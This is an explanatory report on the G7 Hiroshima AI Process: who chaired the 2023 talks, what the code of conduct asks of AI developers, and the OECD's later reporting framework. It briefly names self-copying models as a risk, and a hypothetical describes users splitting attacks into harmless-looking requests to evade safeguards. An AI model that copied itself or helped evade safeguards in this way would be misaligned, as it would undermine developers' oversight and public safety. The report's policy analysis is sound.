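# Who led the G7 Hiroshima AI Process and its code of conduct

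## How Japan set up the process in 2023 and who chaired the talks

The Hiroshima AI Process is the G7's joint work on rules for the most capable AI systems. The G7 is a forum of seven large democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the European Union also takes part. Its leaders launched the process at their summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By December the members had agreed on guiding principles for everyone who builds or uses advanced AI, and on a voluntary code of conduct for developers. Under later presidencies they added a public reporting scheme and won the support of more countries.

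Japan ran the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, with Prime Minister Kishida Fumio as its political sponsor. Matsumoto Takeaki and then Suzuki Junji, successive heads of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), chaired the ministers' discussions. Iida Yoichi, a career MIC official, chaired the working group in which the member governments negotiated the texts.

### How the G7 works

The G7 has no founding treaty, permanent secretariat or power to make law. Its presidency rotates annually among the member countries, and the presiding government sets the agenda and hosts and chairs the meetings. Officials draft and negotiate texts in working groups, ministers adopt them, and leaders endorse the most important ones. The EU never holds the presidency but takes part at every stage. Because each text needs unanimous consent, the presidency has much more control over the topics and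 timing of discussions than over what is finally agreed.

Japan hosted fourteen ministerial meetings around the Hiroshima summit, on subjects from agriculture to urban policy, according to *G7群馬高崎デジタル・技術大臣会合*, part of the annual white paper of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The digital and technology ministers handled AI.

### Takasaki and Hiroshima, April and May

Kishida took up AI before his ministers met. On 10 April 2023 he and his aide Kihara Seiji met Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, before the other G7 leaders did. Kihara (2023) wrote in his newsletter, *せいじ便り 94号*, that the government wanted to hear from a developer first, and that Japan then used its G7 presidency to start international rule-making because AI crosses borders.

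The digital ministers met in Takasaki on 29 and 30 April. According to the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2023), three Japanese ministers shared the chair: Kono Taro (digital transformation), Matsumoto (MIC) and Nishimura Yasutoshi (economy, trade and industry). AI was one of six subjects, alongside cross-border data flows, digital infrastructure, internet governance, emerging technologies and competition. Guests included India, Indonesia, Ukraine, the United Nations, the World Bank and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a policy body whose members are mostly rich democracies.

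Digital Watch's *Multi-stakeholder Discussion on issues about Generative AI* (2023) offers a machine-made transcript of an October session in Kyoto where Iida spoke frankly about the bargaining behind that meeting. The EU was preparing a binding law, the AI Act, while Japan, the United States and others kept to non-binding guidance. Iida wanted all the members to take the same approach. He first pressed the Europeans to accept the importance of an open environment for innovation, arguing that, by the EU's own account, the Act would regulate only high-risk systems and leave most AI free. But the Europeans were still debating the law among themselves, and he could not find what he called a "landing point". So he changed the aim to letting members keep their different systems while working on "interoperability", meaning that a company operating under several sets of rules should be able to understand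 and predict all of them.

Generative AI, which produces text and images, disrupted this plan. Iida recalled that it arrived "all of a sudden" in March or April, too close to the meeting for the ministers to settle anything. They decided to continue talking after Takasaki about five topics: governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use.

At a working lunch in Hiroshima on 19 May, the leaders agreed that the responsible ministers should promptly discuss generative AI under the name "Hiroshima AI Process" and report results within the year, according to the summary in the Japanese Cabinet Office's *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023). The communiqué of 20 May made this a formal mandate, which is reproduced in *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (2023) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The leaders told the ministers to set up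 the process "through a G7 working group", in cooperation with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a body for joint AI projects founded in 2020.

The mandate's list of topics is the Takasaki list with small changes of wording. The summit added a name, a deadline and the leaders' authority. Matsumoto later credited the decision to Kishida personally, which fits the division of labour. The ministers and their officials had worked out what to discuss, and the prime minister made it a priority for heads of government. The mandate called only for "discussions" and did not mention a code of conduct.

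### Iida and the working group

The working group first met on 30 May. Matsumoto had announced the date four days earlier and said that Japan "will lead the G7 discussion" (Komiya, 2023, *G7 officials to hold first meeting on AI regulation next week*, Reuters). He hoped to have suggestions for the leaders by the end of the year.

Most of Iida's career had prepared him for this job, judging by *Yoichi Iida*, a conference biography from Asia Tech x Singapore. He studied economics at the University of Tokyo and in 1988 joined the telecommunications ministry that later became part of MIC. He worked at the OECD secretariat from 1991 to 1993 and at the embassy in Germany from 1998 to 2001. In 2016, when Japan last held the G7 presidency, he chaired the G7's working group on information technology. In 2019 he chaired the digital economy task force of the G20, the larger forum that includes China,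 India and Brazil, and led it to agree on AI principles drawn from the OECD's. That November the OECD's members elected him chair of their committee on digital economy policy.

He still held the OECD post in June 2024, when he listed it beside his G7 post on the title slide of his talk *Japan's Efforts toward Global Governance of AI* (Iida, 2024). So during the 2023 negotiation he chaired both the G7 working group and the OECD committee for the field, while the OECD supplied the group's analysis. That must have made coordination easier, but it also makes it harder to separate the OECD's influence on the texts from Japan's.

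From June to October the group held what Iida described as "dozens" of meetings, all online. It addressed AI developers first because its members thought the development stage was the most urgent, and left companies that deploy AI and people who use it until the end of the year.

Two other Japanese officials often appear in connection with the process, but neither chaired the talks. Murai Hideki, a special adviser to the prime minister, handled Japan's own position. He headed the AI Strategy Team, a group of officials from the ministries with a stake in AI. The team's agenda for 12 July, in the Cabinet Office's *第 9 回 AI 戦略チーム会合 議事要旨* (2023), included a report on the working group's second meeting and an item on the stance Japan should take. Iida, who chaired the international talks, attended as an observer, which let him hear what his own government wanted and gave Murai a link to the negotiation.

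Yoshida Hiroshi's role is less clear. He was MIC's vice-minister for policy coordination, one of its most senior civil servants. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議（第 25 回） ＡＩガバナンス検討会（第 21 回） 合同会議 議事要旨* (2023) lists him well above Iida among the officials at a 30 October meeting of the ministry's AI advisory council. ITU's *AI Governance Day* records that he presented the process at a United Nations event in 2024. He may well have supervised the work, but the public record of 2023 does not show him chairing a session or drafting a text.

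### The code that Brussels and Washington announced

On 31 May, one day after the working group first met, the EU and the United States announced their own code at a meeting in Luleå, Sweden, of their Trade and Technology Council, a forum for transatlantic economic policy. Blenkinsop (2023) reported in *EU tech chief sees draft voluntary AI code within weeks* that Margrethe Vestager, the European Commission's vice-president for digital policy, promised a draft "within the next weeks" and a final text that industry could sign "very, very soon". She suggested that the code might cover external audits and watermarking, which marks content as AI-made.

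Vestager wanted a voluntary code because even in the best case, the AI Act would take effect in two and a half to three years, which she called "way too late". The code could fill the gap until then. Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, said it would be open to "all like-minded countries", according to The Star's *EU, US to ready voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023), and Vestager hoped to bring in Canada, the United Kingdom, Japan and India.

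This was awkward for Japan, which had a forum, a deadline and a list of topics, while two other G7 members had publicly promised a document for companies to sign. The United States acted again in July, when the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies. At a meeting in Tokyo on 4 August, Takaichi Sanae, Japan's minister for science and technology policy, cited those commitments as a sign of how fast other countries were moving and said that Japan needed to act in step with them.

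### Japan's proposal and the September ministerial

She spoke at a session of the AI Strategy Council, a panel of outside experts led by Matsuo Yutaka of the University of Tokyo. The minutes, published by Japan's Cabinet Office as *第4回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), are among the few documents that show the negotiation from inside a member government. Matsumoto gave the timetable that the G7 members had accepted: a ministers' meeting in September, a public consultation in Kyoto on 9 October, an online leaders' meeting in the autumn, and another ministers' meeting before the end of the year. Murai then told the experts that Japan would write a "Japan proposal" for the interim report, taking their comments into account, and use it to lead the international discussion. He warned that the negotiations might require flexibility. The same day, the government set up another team of officials for international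 AI strategy.

Matsumoto chaired the ministerial meeting, held by video on 7 September. It lasted an hour, which suggests that officials had settled nearly everything beforehand. The ministers adopted a ten-item outline of principles for developers and called an international code of conduct for developers an urgent task. They aimed to present both to the leaders. They also promised principles for all AI actors by the end of the year and joint research on detecting AI-made disinformation.

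The experts met again the next day. Murai reported that the G7 had agreed on the outline based on Japan's proposal, despite the short time, according to the Japanese Cabinet Office's *第5回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023). Matsumoto thought it important that the ministers had managed to list fairly detailed items. One of the experts asked who would monitor whether companies followed the code of conduct once it was in place.

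### Kyoto and the leaders' statement

Kishida reshuffled his cabinet in mid-September, halfway through the talks. Suzuki replaced Matsumoto as minister at MIC, and Murai became deputy chief cabinet secretary but continued to lead the AI Strategy Team. Iida kept his post, which gave the talks continuity.

In October Japan hosted the United Nations' annual Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto and used it to consult people outside the G7. Kishida and Suzuki spoke about the process on 9 October. The other speakers in Digital Watch's *OPENING SESSION* (2023) included Kent Walker of Google, Nick Clegg of Meta, the journalist Maria Ressa, a deputy head of the OECD, and officials from Brazil, Indonesia and Singapore. The G7 members met informally the same day and agreed on a version of the principles to release for public comment, according to the chronology in *広島ＡＩプロセスについて* (2023) by Japan's Ministry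 of Internal Affairs and Communications.

The Kyoto forum took place only three weeks before the final text, so outsiders had little time to change it. Iida called the forum one of the "very first steps" in talking to others. Luciano Mazza de Andrade of Brazil's foreign ministry praised Japan's leadership there, but asked it to work more closely with other international organisations so that AI initiatives would not fragment. He also wanted an inclusive dialogue at the United Nations.

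The G7 leaders issued their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023) on 30 October and presented it as building on the ministers' work. They published eleven principles and the code of conduct for developers with it. President Biden signed an executive order on AI the same day, and the United Kingdom opened its AI Safety Summit two days later.

The members had not resolved the disagreement that Iida ran into in the spring, but they had found wording that both sides could sign, for opposite reasons. Foo reported in *G7 to agree AI code of conduct for companies* that the European commissioner Vera Jourova, speaking in Kyoto, called the code a bridge until regulation was in place. Nishimura argued that rules should balance innovation and discipline and should not take the form of uniform regulation in advance, in a written statement to the experts' meeting of 7 November,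 included in the Japanese Cabinet Office's *第6回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023). A government with that view could treat a voluntary code as the rule itself. The arrangement did not oblige the EU to soften its law or Japan and the United States to pass one, and in December the leaders acknowledged that their approaches and policy instruments might differ.

### The December ministerial

The digital ministers held their last meeting of the year by video on 1 December. Suzuki chaired the part on AI and Kono the part on data flows, according to *Results of the G7 Digital Technology Ministers' Meeting* (2023) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Kono therefore had a smaller role in the process than his place at the top of the Takasaki list might suggest. Nishimura co-hosted and again argued for balance. He sought interoperable rules with "countries including the US" so that AI businesses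 could work easily across borders, according to *G7 Digital & Tech Ministers' Meeting Held* (2023) from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry.

The ministers combined the year's texts, an OECD report and a set of joint projects in a Comprehensive Policy Framework. They extended the principles to all AI actors and added a twelfth principle, but did not change the October wording for developers. They also adopted a work plan to win over more countries, persuade more companies to support the code, and introduce tools for monitoring whether companies apply it. These tools were a first step towards answering the expert who had asked about monitoring in September. The leaders approved the package on 6 December. Murai had told the experts in November that Japan wanted the process to continue after its presidency.

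### Who drafted what

Japanese politicians have claimed from the start that their country led the process. Takaichi had proposed G7 talks on principles for AI development in 2016, when she headed Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC). In November 2023 she credited MIC and the Foreign Ministry in particular, and in a message MIC published in March 2026 she again said Japan had led. These claims are Japan's description of its own work as chair, and some would be true of any G7 presidency because the chair calls the meetings.

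The evidence for the principles is better. Murai's remark of 8 September is specific, and he made it a day after the event to people who had seen the proposal. The texts also support his account. The Cabinet Office's *Ｇ７広島AIプロセス 閣僚級会合の概要* (2023) lists the ten items of the September outline, which match the first ten of the final principles in subject and order. The eleventh, on data inputs and the protection of personal data and intellectual property, is the only new subject in the October list. Suzuki had already mentioned the handling of input data in Kyoto on 9 October, but it is not clear which member asked for the addition. If Murai's account is right, the basic structure of the principles came from a Japanese draft. How much the other members changed that draft between 4 August and 7 September is unknown, because the Cabinet Office withheld both the outline that the experts saw in August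 and their comments on it.

In *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023), the European Commission traced the plan for a code of conduct to the 31 May meeting in Luleå and wrote that it had "actively worked" on the texts with its G7 partners since then. A shorter release under the same title quoted the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, who welcomed the documents as "reflecting EU values". The Commission has as much interest in claiming credit as Tokyo does, but the dates partly support its account. Vestager and Blinken were promising a code for companies when the G7's own mandate still covered only discussions, and the ministers did not take up a code until September. Most likely, the transatlantic plan was brought into the G7 talks and Iida's working group turned it into a text.

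Comparing the contents does not settle who contributed what. Watermarking, for instance, was one of Vestager's ideas in May, part of the White House commitments in July and an item in the September outline. The OECD can also claim some credit, since the ministers took their list of shared risks from its report. Ayako Takemi of the University of Tokyo, who has advised the Japanese government, regards that report as the common baseline for the talks. In *Cultivating Cooperation through Sustained Dialogue*, Takemi attributes the agreement more to a long run of questionnaires, consultations and meetings than to summit declarations. The public record does not show which delegation drafted the code or who wrote any particular clause.

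## What the Guiding Principles and the Code of Conduct ask of AI developers

The Comprehensive Policy Framework of December 2023 has four parts: an OECD report on generative AI, the Guiding Principles, the Code of Conduct and a set of joint projects. The code has the most detailed instructions for developers. These instructions are voluntary, and in most cases the developer decides how much to do to follow them.

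### The four parts of the framework

The OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports the G7 governments' answers to a questionnaire. OECD staff drafted it in July and August 2023, and the answers reflect how the governments saw generative AI in the first half of that year. Disinformation was the top risk, followed by copyright, privacy, and then bias and discrimination, as Canada's privacy commissioner told members of parliament, according to openparliament.ca. The G7 ministers' statement of 7 September also lists the opportunities in the report, including higher productivity, new businesses, better healthcare and help with climate change.

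Most of the Guiding Principles are a sentence long. The first eleven date from October 2023. Their title names only organisations developing advanced AI, but the members already wanted all "AI actors", including companies that deploy AI and people who use it, to apply them where relevant. In December the ministers restated them for all AI actors, who should follow each principle as far as it fits their role. The ministers also ruled out an exemption for users of open-source systems. The twelfth principle, on responsible use, has no counterpart in the code. Under it, AI actors should improve their own and other people's digital literacy, including their understanding of how advanced AI can worsen risks such as disinformation. The ministers also encouraged them to share information about new risks and weaknesses.

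The third part, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, uses the eleven developer principles as headings and describes under each one what a developer might do.

The joint projects are the least developed part. The main one in 2023 was a Global Challenge on trust in generative AI, run by the OECD, UNESCO, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) and others to find ways of countering disinformation. Its three phases were collecting ideas, building prototypes, and testing and expanding the best ones, according to Digital Watch's *GPAI*. Japan also proposed a GPAI support centre in Tokyo, after those in Paris and Montreal, for research in line with the principles and the code, according to the ITU Association of Japan's *GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center* (2025).

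### Testing before release and monitoring afterwards

Under Action 1, the longest, developers should test their systems at several points before and after release, in secure environments, using their own staff and independent outsiders. One method is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system do harm. Developers should then reduce the risks they find, document the work, and keep records of datasets and design decisions so that others can trace a problem to its source. The October text is broader than the ministers' September outline, which covered only safety measures before release.

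The G7 members named seven kinds of risk for developers to consider:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which AI could make easier to develop, including for people outside governments
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws
- dangers to health and safety, including from systems that use tools, control physical equipment or interfere with critical infrastructure
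- models that copy themselves or train other models
- harm to individuals, communities or society, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy law
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation
- a single event that sets off a chain reaction affecting a whole city, field of activity or community.

This list does not follow the governments' own ranking. Weapons and cyberattacks come first, disinformation comes sixth, and copyright is missing. One likely reason is the influence of the White House commitments of July 2023. Inflection AI, an American developer that had signed those commitments, wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the code built on them and extended them beyond the United States.

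Under Action 2, developers should watch for weaknesses, incidents and misuse after release, and respond to them. The G7 encouraged developers to let users and outside researchers report problems, for example by paying rewards for finding flaws, and to keep records of reported incidents.

### Public reports and shared information

Under action 3, developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release. It should describe the system's abilities and limits, evaluations of its risks to safety, security, society and human rights, and the results of red-teaming. The report should be clear enough for users, and for companies that build the system into their products, to use the system properly.

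Action 4 covers information that developers share with each other, governments, researchers and the public, including evaluation reports, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The members added incident reporting to this item in October, but did not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb warns in *G7 Leaders Publish AI Code of Conduct* (2023) that companies sharing information this way need to stay within antitrust law.

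The two actions can conflict, because a detailed public account of how testers obtained dangerous output could help someone repeat it. Action 3 has no explicit exception for such material, but the contents it lists are only examples, so a developer could publish a summary and give the details to a public authority under action 4.

### Governance and security

Developers should also write, publish and regularly update policies for managing risk, including privacy policies for personal data, users' prompts and the system's output (action 5). They should train staff in their duties. This action matters because a company's own policy can supply the specific limits that the code lacks.

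Action 6 covers physical security, cybersecurity and insider threats. Developers should protect their algorithms, servers, datasets and model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without the developer's controls, so the code calls for secure storage and limited access to prevent theft and "unsanctioned release". That wording does not prohibit developers from deliberately publishing their weights, as companies do with open-weight models.

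### Labels, research and data

Action 7 is the most direct response to the governments' worry about disinformation. Where technically feasible, developers should mark AI-generated content, for instance with watermarks, and try to build tools that let people check whether a particular system produced it. The marking should identify the service or model but need not identify the user. The G7 also encouraged labels or disclaimers that tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. The September outline did not include the qualification about feasibility.

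Developers should prioritise research on safety and social risks and invest in ways to reduce them (action 8). They should also prioritise systems that help with problems such as climate change, health and education (action 9), and help develop international technical standards (action 10). None of these actions specifies an amount or share of spending, so a large company could cite a single health project as evidence for action 9. The wording on standards became weaker, from "alignment with" recognised standards in the ministers' September text to adopting them "where appropriate" in October.

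Action 11 covers data, privacy and intellectual property. The G7 encouraged developers to manage the quality of training data to limit harmful bias, and to respect privacy and copyright. Possible measures include training techniques that protect privacy and tests to ensure that a system does not reveal confidential data. Cleary Gottlieb found it unclear how companies should comply. The framework does little to protect copyright, although governments had ranked that risk second. *Who Owns the Knowledge?* (2025) notes that the framework defers to existing copyright law and creates no new protection.

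### What the text leaves open

The code applies to developers of "the most advanced AI systems", including foundation models (large models that can be adapted to many tasks) and generative AI. It sets no threshold for computing power, data or capability. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) suggests that the members wanted room for the technology to change. This is plausible, since any threshold chosen in 2023 would soon have been out of date. But a company that adapts another firm's model for its own product cannot tell from the text whether it counts as a developer, or which of the two firms should do the testing.

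The code also does not specify how much testing is enough. Systems should not pose "unreasonable risks", but the members did not say which risks are unreasonable, which tests to run or what result should stop a release. The OECD later analysed reports from 20 organisations and found that their approaches to identifying and evaluating risk varied widely.

The G7 members included something close to a prohibition in the code's introduction. It says organisations should not build or release advanced systems in ways that help terrorists or criminals, weaken democratic values, do particular harm to people or communities, or create substantial risks to safety, security or human rights. However, developers decide for themselves whether a risk is substantial.

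Breaking the code carries no penalty, and no body hears complaints. The G7 members promised only to develop monitoring tools, which later became public reporting through the OECD. A company may still face consequences under national law for breaking its promises. *The Illusion of International Consensus* (Schildkraut and Millar, 2024) points out that the US Federal Trade Commission can punish deceptive business practices, and that the White House commitments may have become enforceable because companies made them in public. The same reasoning could apply to an American company that publicly endorses the G7 code and then ignores it. Habuka and Socol de la Osa add that businesses can refer to such codes in contracts, and that codes can influence decisions about liability.

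### An example: a dangerous capability and then misuse

Suppose a developer is three weeks from releasing a model. The developer's testers discover that the model can find unknown flaws in the software that controls water-treatment plants and write working attacks, with little help from a skilled person.

Action 1 applies first. The finding falls under both offensive cyber capabilities and critical infrastructure, so the developer should evaluate the danger, reduce it, document what it did, and use independent testers at some stage. But the G7 members noted that cyber capabilities can be useful for defence and may be appropriate to include in a system. The developer may therefore remove the capability, train the model to refuse such requests, limit access to approved security teams, or postpone the release. It may also release on schedule, without anyone's permission, if it judges the remaining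 risk acceptable.

Action 6 also calls for stronger security, because the weights are now more valuable to an attacker. Under action 4, the developer should share what it knows about the capability with other developers and, as appropriate, with public authorities, though it chooses which authorities to tell and when. At release, its transparency report should cover the evaluation and the red-teaming results. If the developer has already published a risk policy under action 5 with a rule for this situation, outsiders can check whether it followed the rule, but a vague policy gives them little to compare its decision with.

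Two weeks after release, the developer notices a group of accounts splitting attacks into small, harmless-looking requests to get past the safeguards. Action 2 covers this kind of pattern, so the developer should investigate, take suitable steps against the misuse and keep a record. Action 4 expressly lists attempts to circumvent safeguards among the information to share, and action 3 calls for updating the public documentation.

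The code does not specify whether to close the accounts, add new filters or withdraw the model. It sets no specific deadline for notifying a government and does not mention warning the plants' operators. A company could claim to have followed the code whether it withdrew the model the same day or added a filter a month later.

### Does the code hide disagreement or help to bridge it?

Schildkraut and Millar, lawyers at Arnold & Porter, argue that the G7 governments agreed on broad principles because they could not agree on regulation. They cite reports that the EU wanted the code to follow its AI Act and that the United States resisted. In *Generative AI*, a 2023 report for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, Malgieri and Kamath trace the G7 texts to EU and US drafts. Their comparison of national policies shows the same split between binding and voluntary rules that Iida had faced in the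 spring, with Japan planning no statute on generative AI.

Schildkraut and Millar find the decisive evidence in the code's provision that jurisdictions may implement the actions "in different ways". The September statement specified that members could use laws, voluntary commitments, other instruments or a mixture. A company operating in several countries would still have to meet the strictest rules or stay out of some markets.

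Habuka and Socol de la Osa, legal scholars at Kyoto and Hitotsubashi universities, compared the code with policies in Canada, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States and found considerable overlap. They see the code as a link between these systems. Governments could refer to it in their own rules or copy its contents. Japan had already put the principles for advanced AI into its voluntary *AI Guidelines for Business* of April 2024, which suits what Ichikawa (2025) calls its "soft-law approach". The EU could use the code when preparing the codes of practice that accompany the AI Act. But Habuka and Socol de la Osa concede that the code's lack of detail limits its practical use. They want the G7 to add common definitions and standard formats for transparency and incident reports.

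The text partly supports each side. The code does not provide interoperability as Schildkraut and Millar use the word, meaning that obeying one country's rules counts as obeying another's. No government has to accept a test or report because another government did. But "hiding" is too strong a word for a disagreement that the members acknowledged in the code and again in their December statement. It is easier to criticize the ministers for calling the result the "first successful international framework" of its kind, which made the agreement sound deeper than it was.

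The overlap that Habuka and Socol de la Osa found is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any serious AI policy will mention testing, transparency and security. The overlap is most useful where countries ask for similar work but differ in how much they expect. A developer can test a model once, keep good records and use those records to answer several governments, even if the EU demands more detail than Japan.

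The code is much less useful where laws conflict, and copyright is the clearest case. Japanese law shielded developers of foundation models from copyright claims, according to Malgieri and Kamath, while EU negotiators were considering rules on respecting copyright holders' right to opt out of AI training. The AI Act would also require these developers to publish detailed summaries of their training data, as Schildkraut and Millar note. Action 11 is compatible with both systems because it only encourages "appropriate safeguards" and tells developers to obey the applicable law. To find out whether it may train on a particular collection of books, a developer still has to consult each country's law.

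## How Italy's presidency and the OECD built public reporting on the code

In 2023 a company could endorse the Code of Conduct without changing anything, and outsiders could not tell. The G7 ministers had promised monitoring tools but left their design to the next presidency. Italy took the chair in January 2024 and asked the OECD to do most of the design work. The OECD produced a questionnaire that organisations answer publicly. Customers, researchers and governments now have much more information than before, but nobody verifies the answers.

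### From Trento to the OECD's website

The G7's industry and technology ministers made monitoring the code an official task at their meeting in Trento on 15 March 2024. The G7's Digital and Tech Working Group then asked the OECD to "identify and develop appropriate mechanisms" for monitoring, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting framework* (2024). G7 leaders backed the plan at their Apulia summit in June.

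Adolfo Urso, the minister for enterprises, and Alessio Butti, the undersecretary for innovation in the prime minister's office, led the digital ministers' meetings for Italy that year. The UK government credits the working group and the OECD in its account of the pilot and names neither politician, so officials probably did most of the design. Japan also kept a link to the work through Iida, who had chaired the 2023 talks and, according to the title slide of Teramura and Iida (2025), *Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework*, still chaired the OECD's digital policy committee in July 2025.

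OECD staff drafted the questions with advice from companies, universities, research institutes and civil society groups. Between 9 July and 6 September 2024, the staff tested the draft with 20 volunteer organisations from ten countries: Canada, Denmark, Germany, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. None came from Italy or France. The volunteers included developers of advanced AI, start-ups, academic bodies and firms that audit AI systems. The OECD presented the results to the G7 members on 18 September.

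The questionnaire was still unfinished when the digital ministers met in Cernobbio on 15 October. The overview of the pilot, published that day, listed the OECD's tasks for the rest of the year, which were to compare the draft with other reporting schemes to avoid duplication, look for ways to shorten it, design an online form and propose a brand for participants. By late December the members had agreed on the final questions and the procedure, as MIC announced in *Finalization of the "Reporting Framework" for the International Code of Conduct* (2024).

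The OECD opened the reporting framework on 7 February 2025, just before an international AI summit in Paris. Canada held the G7 presidency by then. Seven Japanese companies, including Fujitsu, NEC and SoftBank, had already said they would take part, according to MIC's *Launch of the "Reporting Framework" for the International Code of Conduct* (2025).

### How the reporting works

The first version had 39 questions in seven sections. MIC's June 2026 guide for participants matches each section to the code's eleven actions:

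| Section | Main subjects | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | classifying risks, testing | 1, 4, 6, 10 |
| 2. Risk management and information security | reducing risks, data quality, privacy, copyright, cybersecurity | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 |
| 3. Transparency reporting | systems' abilities and limits, data sources | 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| 4. Governance and incident management | internal policies, staff training, incident records | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
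| 5. Content authentication | labels, watermarks | 7, 10 |
| 6. Research and investment | safety research, social and environmental risks | 1, 8 |
| 7. Human and global interests | socially useful projects, digital literacy | 9 |

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires an organisation to answer every question, attest that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge, and report again at least every 12 months. Organisations write their own answers, at any length, and the OECD publishes them in full. OECD staff check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that every question has an answer and that the links work, but they do "not assess or verify the substance of submissions".

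Organisations that commit to the code and complete the questionnaire may appear with their logos under the HAIP brand, named after the initials of the process. The OECD states that this listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code.

The OECD can remove an organisation that skips its yearly report, gives false information or acts against what it reported. Removal is the code's only sanction, and it is a weak one. OECD staff do not examine the substance of reports, so they would probably learn of a false answer only if a journalist, a competitor or an employee exposed it. They may also be lenient about deadlines. All 19 organisations from the first round, whose reports were due in mid-April 2025, were still on MIC's list of participants on 1 May 2026, so either all of them had updated their reports or the OECD had let some run late.

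### Who has reported

The OECD published 19 reports in April 2025. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, brought the total to 20 by June. Amazon, Hitachi, the Japanese AI company ABEJA and the Danish company Milestone had joined by November, and the Indian company Infosys was the 25th participant on MIC's list of 1 May 2026.

Nine of the 25 participants were Japanese and seven were American. None came from France, the United Kingdom or Italy, whose presidency had commissioned the scheme. MIC's early recruiting probably explains part of Japan's large share.

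On 28 May 2026 the OECD replaced the questionnaire with version 2.0. MIC counted 57 organisations that had pledged to complete it. By the end of September the OECD had received 31 reports, according to *Inside AI risk management*, a November 2026 article by OECD staff members Sara Rendtorff-Smith, Eunseo Dana Choi and Lucia Russo. So at least 26 of the 57 had not yet reported, and the number is higher if some of the 31 reports came from organisations that had never pledged.

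The leading developers' record is mixed. The table combines MIC's list of first-version participants with the pledges listed in the OECD's launch announcement (2026).

| Developer | Reported under version 1.0 | Listed as pledging for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | yes | yes |
| Microsoft | yes | yes |
| Amazon | yes | yes |
| Anthropic | yes | no |
| Google | yes | no |
| Mistral AI | no | yes |
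| Cohere | no | yes |
| Meta | no | no |
| xAI | no | no |

Absence from the second list doesn't prove that a company refused, because the published list is slightly shorter than MIC's count of 57 and organisations can report without pledging first. But Meta, xAI and all the Chinese developers are missing from both lists. Organisations can take part only if they are based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI, and China meets none of these conditions.

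Many of the new participants are French companies, and several, such as the Paris transport operator RATP and the German online retailer Zalando, mainly use AI or build it into products. They broaden the range of companies involved, but they have little to report on the dangers at the top of the code's list, such as help with weapons and cyberattacks. Coverage of those dangers depends on whether the few companies with the most capable models keep reporting.

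### What the OECD found in the first reports

In *How are AI developers managing risks?*, Perset and Fialho Esposito (2025) analysed the reports of 20 organisations for the OECD and described common practices in each of the seven areas, based on the organisations' own answers. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page gives the number of organisations as 25, but fewer than 25 reports existed when the paper appeared on 25 September 2025.

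The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* found that the largest technology firms were more concerned than other participants with risks to society as a whole, and more advanced in evaluating them. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which extra safeguards apply. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, through their policies or product design, but only some larger firms were trying out watermarks and similar technical markers. Companies that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly in contracts, which the public does not see. Several participants found that writing their reports clarified which of their teams was responsible for what.

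The finding on watermarks is more believable than most of the others, because companies have little reason to understate their own progress. The positive findings need more caution. When it announced the paper, the OECD said leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure, but the evidence shows only that they reported taking such steps. It also can't show that the code caused them, because the companies with the best policies are also the most likely to volunteer.

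### How OpenAI and a school answered the same question

In the third question of section 1, the OECD asks how an organisation tests, for instance by red-teaming, whether a system is fit to move "beyond the development stage". OpenAI and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea both answered this question in April 2025.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes red-teaming by people and by automated systems. Before releasing GPT-4o, the company worked with more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages and had access to versions of the model for several months. OpenAI also worked with the American and British governments' AI safety institutes and with two independent evaluators, METR and Apollo, and linked to documents with some of their findings.

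Timothy Kang, who wrote Fayston Preparatory School's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), had designed a set of rules for using AI in schools. In the report, he describes a plan to test educational systems for biased feedback, deliberate misuse and unexpected interactions with students. The tests were "intended to be implemented during pilot phases", and independent advisers would review them. Kang said that no school had used the rules yet.

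OpenAI had tested actual models with outside help, and a researcher can follow the links in its report to compare its account with what the evaluators published. Kang had a plan but no results. But the OECD published both reports under the same brand and counted each as one of the 19.

In its answer, OpenAI explains who tested the model and for how long, but not what result would have stopped the release, which matters most for the question. Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI says a model with a "High" capability score needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks before release, but doesn't define what is sufficient. The answer also leaves out what the testers found and OpenAI decided to accept, and whether later models were treated the same way as GPT-4o, which was almost a year old by then.

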